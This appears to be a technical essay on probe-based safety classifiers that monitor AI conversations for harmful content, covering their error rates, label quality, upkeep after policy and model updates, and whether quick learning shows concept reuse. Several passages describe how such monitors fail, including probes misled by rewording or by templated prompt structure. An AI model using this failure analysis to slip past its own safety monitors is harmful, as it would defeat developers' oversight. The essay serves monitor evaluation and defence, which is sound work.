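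Breaking down the results by source is an easier way to look for gaps. Alfano and colleagues built Iris Cyber Probe for Reflection AI's Beam model and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test set, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model they prompted with the policy and calibrated to the same target, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks.

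The probe's false-positive rate varied greatly by source. It flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the automated attack campaign, 6.9% from deployment data, 9.6% from one outside vendor, and 19.3% from another. The 19.3% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. The probe flagged 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

The probe also lost its lead on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues had trained it on a million labelled chunks, but most came from long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark of isolated requests, it caught 79% of harmful requests at the same setting. At false-positive rates below 10%, all three LLM classifiers in the comparison ranked these requests better than the probe did.

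### Classifiers that are too weak

A developer can strengthen a probe-based classifier by using a more complex probe or by reading the activations of a more capable model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) tested the first option by adding products of activations, such as h₁h₂, to a linear probe's weighted sum. Products can express rules that a weighted sum can't, such as the earlier example that restricts harmful chemistry and persuasive writing about elections but no other combination of those features. One product can represent "harmful and chemistry" and another "persuasive and elections".

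The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 labelled training prompts. Allowing products of up to five activations raised F1 on the test set by 0.04 to 1.35 points, depending on the model. The choice of model made a larger difference, with a linear probe scoring 83.2 on Llama 3.2 3B and 88.0 on Gemma 3 27B, although these models differ in more than size.

The validation scores suggest that most of the remaining errors have another cause. On Gemma, the linear probe's F1 was 97.8 on prompts held out from the training set and 88.0 on the separate test set. The more complex probe scored 98.3 and 88.9. Both probes had learned the training distribution almost perfectly, so most of the ten-point gap must come from differences between the two sets, either in the prompts or in how people or models labelled them. Labelling is a plausible cause, because annotators often disagreed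 with WildGuardMix's original labels when they relabelled its prompts.

The gain on a single clause can also be larger than the average gain of about one point. Oldfield and colleagues found that the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for some categories of harm. A developer should therefore compare weak and strong classifiers on each clause separately.

In Alfano and colleagues' experiment, a stronger probe helped much more. A probe that scored each token separately caught 83% of harmful chunks, while the recurrent probe caught 93%. Both used the same million labels and were calibrated to the same target. The two types had performed about equally well at 10,000 chunks, so a comparison on a small dataset can miss a limitation that matters with more data.

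Errors on specialist chemistry are harder to diagnose. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers had false-positive rates of 1.50% on MMLU's chemistry questions and 26.05% on GPQA's. The researchers think these errors mainly reflect the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, since larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same robustness to attacks. That makes sense, because deciding whether a question about an unfamiliar reaction could help someone make a nerve agent may require knowing what the reaction produces.

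Missing data could contribute too. The constitution's permitted chemistry includes cooking, cosmetics, fireworks and school laboratory work, but little that resembles a postgraduate exam. A larger model may be better at generalizing from school chemistry to advanced chemistry. To separate the two explanations, a developer could keep the classifier the same size and add harmless advanced questions to its training data. If the false positives disappeared, that would mean the small classifier had enough capacity.

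The size comparison also fixed robustness at only 20%, so although it shows that larger classifiers help, it doesn't show how large a classifier must be to handle advanced chemistry at the stricter settings a developer would use.

### Wrong or inconsistent labels

Mistakes in the test labels can make a good classifier look as if it has stopped improving. If a classifier's true error rate is r and a random share e of the test labels are wrong, it will disagree with the labels at a rate of

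r(1 − e) + e(1 − r)

If a classifier's true error rate is 3% and 5% of the test labels are wrong, its apparent error rate is 7.7%. Even a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong 5% of the time.

Reviewers can check this without relabelling everything by looking at the conversations where the classifier and the label disagree. In a test set of 1,000 conversations, the classifier in this example would disagree with about 77 labels, and more than 60% of those disagreements would be label mistakes. The reviewers shouldn't know which verdict came from the classifier. They should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because a classifier trained on an LLM's verdicts can learn that LLM's consistent mistakes, which then wouldn't show up as disagreements.

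Labelling errors probably account for some of the false positives in Alfano and colleagues' results. Their probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless conversations, but 21% of the chunks that the LLM judge had labelled harmless in harmful conversations. The researchers suspected that the judge had mislabelled many of these chunks, but they didn't correct the labels or count the mistakes, so the probe's true false-positive rate on chunks is uncertain.

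The judge left 99 requests and replies unlabelled in the test data, and 80 of them were user requests in the deployment data. Doubtful cases were therefore much more common there than in the automated campaign. Alfano and colleagues excluded unlabelled chunks from both training and testing, so the 93.1% detection rate doesn't cover the cases where the policy was hardest to apply.

Labels can also be correct but too coarse. In another experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained matching probes on the same conversations, with either one label per chunk or one label per conversation. The probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, while those trained on conversation labels scored about 0.60 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at identifying conversations that contained any harm, scoring 0.95 to 0.96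 versus about 0.94 to 0.95. A developer who wants to block only the harmful part of a conversation could therefore gain a lot from labeling each chunk, without collecting new conversations.

### The cost of revising a policy

When a developer revises a clause, only examples whose verdict changes need new labels. A new exemption can only turn restricted content into permitted content, so reviewers only have to check the restricted examples. For a new restriction, they only have to check the permitted ones. If a revision moves a boundary in both directions, they may have to check examples on both sides.

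Recording which clause each label depends on can reduce the work of relabelling when the policy changes. Suppose a developer has labelled 4,000 conversations as restricted, 300 of them under a clause that is about to gain an exemption. Reviewers can check just those 300 if the clause was recorded, but they may have to search all 4,000 if the label is only "restricted". They also need to update the labels in the test set and in the conversations used to set the threshold, since otherwise the developer would measure the new classifier against the old policy.

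Examples written from a constitution already have this record, because each one comes from a particular entry. If a developer decided to restrict counterfeiting, it could move that entry to the restricted list and relabel all its examples at once. Splitting an entry takes more work. If the developer permitted replica banknotes for films but restricted other counterfeits, it would have to sort the old examples or generate new ones for each of the two new entries. Sharma and colleagues present the ability to edit the constitution and generate new data as one of their method's main advantages, but they don't measure how many examples a revised entry needs.

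An LLM judge could also reduce the work of revising a policy. If a developer used a judge like Alfano and colleagues' and stored its answers to the policy questions, changing one question would affect only the chunks to which the judge had applied that question. The developer would still have to retrain the probe. Alfano and colleagues note that their probe implements one fixed cyber policy for one particular model. They hope to develop probes that accept a new policy as a prompt and so don't need retraining.

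Published experiments don't seem to include a learning curve for a single revised clause. The number of examples needed probably depends on how much the revision departs from distinctions the classifier already makes. Exempting all questions about pesticides might take few examples, while exempting only those from licensed professionals could take many more and would require evidence of the licence.

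### The cost of updating the model

A model update can break a probe by changing the activations, even if the policy and its labels stay the same. Suppose an update swapped the two activations in the two-number model. The request for mustard gas would move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), and its total would fall from 2.5 to −2. The request for mustard would move from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), and its total would rise from −1.5 to 1.5. The old probe would now flag the request for mustard and allow the one for mustard gas, even though the activations would still separate the two requests.

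In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often something like this happens. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using at most about 600 labelled prompts per probe, and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. The 2,520 cases covered four detection tasks and six layers of each model.

When an update only quantized the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, 1.9% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. About 43% lost that much after fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and 54% did when Duan combined LoRA with quantization.

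The damage also depended on the task. The table gives results across all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantization.

| Task | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Probes losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High stakes | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
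| Safe or unsafe request | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

The losses in recall are more serious than the changes in AUROC suggest, especially for harmful requests and high stakes. But the recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate means only one or two false alarms.

Even so, the distinctions had mostly survived, because probes that Duan retrained on the updated models' activations recovered most of the lost performance. This fits the explanation in *Feature Drift* (2026) that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts a model already has and changes when they become active. A probe's old weights may then point in the wrong direction even though the information is still there.

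A developer can often repair this without new labels. In the two-number model, running the same texts through the old and new versions would reveal the swap, and swapping the probe's weights would restore every score. Real updates require a more complicated realignment, but the principle is the same. Duan tested realignment on 111 probes that needed repair, and it worked on all of them without any labelled examples from the updated model.

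These were small models, and every update kept the same architecture. A new generation of model may change the number of layers and activations, so a developer might have to train a new probe. The developer could still reuse its labelled conversations by running them through the new model. Alfano and colleagues' probes all read Beam's activations, whichever model wrote the conversation. On conversations that Beam wrote, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations scored 0.897 and one trained on Beam's own scored 0.926. Old conversations therefore keep most of their value, though labelling some of the new model's replies may help.

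The developer also has to check the threshold again, since a repaired probe can rank conversations correctly even if all its scores have shifted slightly up or down. Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.1% still takes about 3,000 permitted conversations. The old ones can be reused if they still resemble current traffic, but users may bring new kinds of requests to a more capable model, which will need new labels.

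## Whether a fast learning curve shows that the model already had the concept

When a probe learns a policy from a few dozen labels, it is tempting to conclude that the model already had the concept and the labels only helped the probe find it. Written out, the argument is:

1. The probe's learning curve flattens after a few labels.
2. If the model had not represented the concept, the probe would have needed many more labels.
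3. The probe has learned the policy line, and not an easier cue that usually gives the same answer.
4. Therefore, the model already represented what the policy needs.

A fast learning curve is some evidence of concept reuse, which means fitting a new boundary mostly from distinctions the model already represents, because a few labels contain so little information. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so twenty labels can single out at most one rule in 2²⁰, or about a million. A hundred new conversations can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. If the probe labels nearly all of those conversations correctly, most of that information must have come from somewhere other than the twenty labels, and the model's activations are the obvious source.

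But the model may have had only the separate concepts that make up the policy. Suppose it represents 1,000 concepts, and the policy restricts content that combines two of them, such as harm and chemistry. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so in principle about 19 well-chosen labels could identify the right one. The curve would be fast even if the model had never combined those two before.

### Flattening at the wrong level

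A curve can also flatten quickly because the probe has learned the wrong concept. In the earlier example of 10,000 exchanges, a perfect detector of general harm had an AUROC of about 0.94 on the developer's policy, even though seven out of eight of its alarms were false. A probe that learned only general harm, from 20 examples, would have a curve that rises steeply and levels off at about 0.94. The developer would have to plot a separate curve for the disagreement region to notice the problem.

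In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report a probe that learned quickly but whose score stayed low. They trained probes on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, much of it subtle or disguised. On Llama 3.2 3B, a probe's F1 was 0.736 with 200 examples and only 0.766 with 10,000. If half of the texts are toxic, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 0.67. A probe on UAE-Large, a model that turns text into vectors, scored lower with 200 examples, at 0.725, but reached 0.784 with 10,000, so the representation that gave faster learning turned out to be less useful.

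### Comparing with arbitrary labels

To claim that a probe would have needed many more labels if the model lacked the concept, researchers need a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a made-up task. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "river" drew the tag for adverbs, every "river" counted as an adverb. The model can't have learned this rule in advance, so the probe has to memorise it.

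Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, because the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

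They also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. For parts of speech, smaller training sets increased selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task, which suggests that the real task needs fewer examples than the arbitrary one. But when the probe had to find which other word each word depends on grammatically, small training sets significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

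Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that activations may still contain the information needed to learn random labels. A probe can learn random tags for words if the activations identify each word, which they usually do. The prompt-based probe in that study scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had indicated the opposite.

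The same problem would arise with harm policies. A probe might quickly learn a made-up rule that restricts conversations about trains and tax returns, because the model already represents both topics. That result would show how many labels it takes to combine unrelated concepts the model already has, not how many it would take if the model had no relevant concepts.

### Adding up a learning curve

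Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a curve's speed and level into one number. Imagine that Alice and Bob have the same conversations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block at full price, which is one bit for each yes-or-no label. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to predict the next one. The better the predictions, the fewer bits Alice has to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length:

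L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of classes. The term pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose the same probe learns either a policy or an arbitrary rule from 160 labels. The last two columns give the average number of bits needed to encode each label.

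| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Policy | Arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 81–160 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total bits | | 56 | 111 |

Using 0.2 bits per label means that the probe typically gives the right label a probability of about 0.87. Sending the labels without a probe would take 160 bits, so the probe saves 104 bits for the policy and 49 for the arbitrary rule. With enough data, the two probes might reach the same accuracy, but the difference in description length would still reflect how much longer the arbitrary rule took to learn.

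Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this measure. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302), as expected if ELMo represents parts of speech better than a made-up rule. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length always ranked them correctly.

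They also replaced most of ELMo's trained weights with random ones, keeping only its representations of individual words. In a second part-of-speech experiment, accuracy on the real tags fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. A probe with enough labels can thus compensate for much of what a representation lacks. The increase in description length supports the premise that a missing concept slows learning, at least for grammar.

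Description length is a fair way to compare policies only if they restrict the same share of conversations. If a policy restricts only 10% of them, a code that uses this fact needs just 0.47 bits per label on average, even before the probe learns anything. A rule that restricts few conversations would therefore look easy to learn.

### Easier cues

A probe can learn any feature that separates its training classes, even one unrelated to the policy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate too.

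Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded these prompts to change their structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned what a typical prompt in the harmful dataset looks like.

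One of these probes, on Gemma 3 27B, caught none of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar dataset, HarmBench, but flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another, Dolly. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench prompt would flag at least as many Dolly prompts.

These experiments are good evidence that the probes learned the wrong cue. They don't show that the models lack a concept of harm, because a probe could succeed on the training data without using one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. On types of prompt left out of training, these probes beat classifiers given only the words by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they had learned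 more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they still relied partly on how harmful a prompt sounded.

A developer can remove topic as a cue by pairing the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, as Checkervarty did in three of the four harm test sets. Recognising the topic alone would give an AUROC of 0.5 on these three sets. Probes trained on 80 synthetic examples had average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.95, so they must have learned something about the replies.

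Pairs can still contain shortcuts. In one of the three sets, the harmless replies are refusals written from a template, so a probe that only recognised refusals would do very well. The other two sets avoid this by taking a dilemma and pairing a reply that recommends the harmful option with one that recommends the alternative.

General harm is an easier cue to learn than a developer's policy, and pairs of requests that differ in harm don't remove that cue. The developer also needs pairs of requests that are about equally harmful but get different verdicts under the policy, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe and one for ransomware.

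Ermellino and colleagues tested probes on data closer to real policies, using 500 training examples from each domain of Poly-Guard, the benchmark based on published policies. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average F1 was 0.990 for finance and 0.925 for education. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.955 and 0.851, so Llama's high scores are not strong evidence of concept reuse. On the education data, a probe on BERT's input layer, which represents words before the model has combined them, had an AUROC of 0.97, and no later layer did better. Much of the distinction between the two classes was apparently in the vocabulary.

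Ermellino and colleagues also try to show that the model uses the direction their probe found. They subtracted a multiple α of that direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, and nearly all the verdicts changed to "safe". But the verdicts came from the same probe. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the probe's new total is

w · (h − αŵ) + b = w · h + b − α|w|

This falls below zero for any large enough α, whatever the model does with the direction. A better test would measure a change in the model's own behaviour, such as how often it refuses.

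### Labels written by a language model

A probe that avoids all these shortcuts may still have learned another model's judgement instead of the developer's. LLMs assigned or confirmed all of Checkervarty's labels, and Checkervarty checked 30% to 40% of the harm and instruction labels by hand. The activations also come from an LLM, which probably learned from much of the same text as the LLMs that judged the labels. A fast learning curve might therefore show only that two LLMs classify harm similarly.

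Errors in LLM labels are probably a minor concern for ordinary harm, because LLMs and people agree about most cases, but they matter more for a developer's policy. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 conversations, the policy departs from general harm in 100 of them, and the LLM mislabels 60 of those 100 because it judges them by general harm instead. A probe that learned the LLM's labels perfectly would score 100% on test labels from the same LLM, but it would be wrong about most cases where the policy departs from general harm.

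A developer can test for this by having an LLM and human reviewers label the same training conversations. If probes trained on the two sets of labels do equally well on conversations that the reviewers labelled, the LLM's labels are probably good enough. The test conversations should include the ones the LLM judges disagreed on. Leaving them out, as Checkervarty did for the harm labels, removes difficult cases and probably makes the learning curve steeper.

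### Pretraining or post-training

Even if the model did represent the concept, it may have learned it during post-training, from examples that the probe's label count doesn't include. All four models that Checkervarty probed were post-trained, so their learning curves can't show whether the concept came from pretraining or post-training.

The study of base models and their successors is more informative. It trained probes on four base models using a few hundred XSTest prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from them. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. In the reasoning models, directions for distinctions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts.

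Pretraining therefore seems to supply much of what a probe needs to recognise harmful requests. The study didn't vary the number of labels, so a probe on a base model might still need more of them than a probe on its chat version. Pretraining text may also include chatbot refusals and published usage policies, so even a base model may have seen some safety rules.

Sharma and colleagues got their best chemical-weapons classifiers by starting from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. This also suggests that post-training did not supply the distinctions this policy needs. If it had, the post-trained versions should have had an advantage. They recommend starting from a base model because it is easier to adapt. But they fine-tuned each classifier on a large dataset, so the comparison shows final performance, not how few labels are enough.

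### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe on a post-trained model might also be detecting the model's decision to refuse rather than its recognition of harm. Such a probe could learn the model's current rules from very few labels and then perform poorly on a revised rule that the model doesn't yet follow.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports one probe that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that predicts which of 300 harmful prompts the model will refuse. After fine-tuning on reasoning data, which can weaken a model's safety behaviour, the harm probes were still about 98% accurate on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models could still recognise harm, even if their behaviour had changed.

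This suggests that the two are at least partly separate. But the researchers trained new probes after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show which signal the original probes used. The starting models also refused 86% to 91% of the harmful prompts, so they had probably already received safety training. A stronger test would use harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses, because a harm probe and a refusal probe should give opposite results on them.

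Using a base model doesn't completely solve the problem, because even base models have some internal structure related to refusal, according to earlier work cited in the study of base models and their successors.

### Reuse that the validation loss misses

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a possible sign of concept reuse that a learning curve on synthetic data could miss. They compared large models in which they retrained only the last few layers with smaller models they trained in full. They measured how well each classifier fitted the synthetic data by its loss on the final 100 batches of training, about 3,200 prompts. Each classifier went through the data only once, so these prompts were new to it.

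The partly retrained classifiers had a much higher loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the separate test set. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model's representations helped the partly retrained classifiers handle the unfamiliar prompts in the test set.

Concept reuse would explain this result. A classifier that has to rely on a large model's existing distinctions can't fit every peculiarity of the synthetic data, but those distinctions may also apply to new kinds of prompt. But the comparison changed both the model's size and the number of layers trained. Retraining the whole large model worked slightly better than retraining part of it, so the advantage seems to come from using a larger model, not from leaving most of it unchanged.

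### Labelling the same texts three ways

The most direct test of concept reuse would keep the texts fixed and change only the labels. Suppose researchers collect 2,000 conversations in four equal groups: harmful and restricted, harmful and permitted, harmless and restricted, and harmless and permitted. Each group covers ten topics. They then label all the conversations three times:

- by general harm, so that both harmful groups are positive
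- by the developer's policy, so that both restricted groups are positive
- by an arbitrary rule, which makes five randomly chosen topics in each group positive

Each labelling makes 1,000 conversations and 20 topics positive, so differences between the curves can't come from the share of positives or the number of topics. A probe that has learned only general harm has an AUROC of 0.5 on the policy, because half of the harmful conversations and half of the harmless ones are restricted. The researchers would train the same type of probe for each labelling on samples of 10, 20, 40 and more conversations, then compare the levels, half-gain sizes and description lengths. They should repeat the third labelling with several random rules, in case one happens to match something the model represents.

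If the policy's curve is almost as fast as the curve for general harm, and much faster than the arbitrary ones, the model probably already had the necessary distinctions in a form the probe could use. If it is about as slow as the arbitrary curves, the probe is probably learning the policy from the labels one topic at a time. A curve in between would suggest that the probe is combining existing concepts and learning the exceptions from examples. Running the experiment on a base model and its post-trained version would also help show where the distinctions came from.

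Some harm policies give different verdicts within a topic, for example because of an exemption. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit such policies. Its probes predict which of a model's internal states, taken from different positions in its reasoning, will lead to a correct answer. To check that the probes don't rely only on position, the researchers shuffle the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other. Researchers could similarly shuffle a policy's verdicts within each topic to see whether a probe has learned the exemption or only the topic.

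It is unclear whether anyone has run all three labellings for a harm policy. Hewitt and Liang, and later Voita and Titov, compared real and arbitrary labels on the same texts, but their real labels described grammar. Checkervarty compared three concepts with the same probe design, but each concept had its own texts and there was no arbitrary rule. Ermellino and colleagues also used different texts for each policy domain. When the texts differ, a probe may learn one concept faster simply because that concept's conversations are easier to tell apart.

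### What a slow curve would show

A slow curve shows that one type of probe needs many labels to learn a rule from one set of activations, not that the model lacks the concept. The probe may be reading the wrong layer or combining the tokens badly, or the model may represent the concept in a way that a weighted sum can't pick out. Learning is also slower when the labels are inconsistent, or when the policy covers many kinds of conversation, even if the probe can learn each kind from about ten examples.

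The model may also be able to apply the policy without doing so automatically. Suppose it gives the right verdicts when the policy is in its prompt, but a probe trained on activations from the conversations alone learns slowly. The model can evidently draw the distinction, but it may not compute it while answering an ordinary question. Adding a question about the policy before reading the activations, as Tillman and Mossing did with broader categories, might then help the probe learn much faster.

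The evidence that the model lacks the concept would be stronger if the policy's learning curve stayed as slow as the arbitrary ones across several layers and probe types, and if the model also failed to apply the policy when prompted with it.
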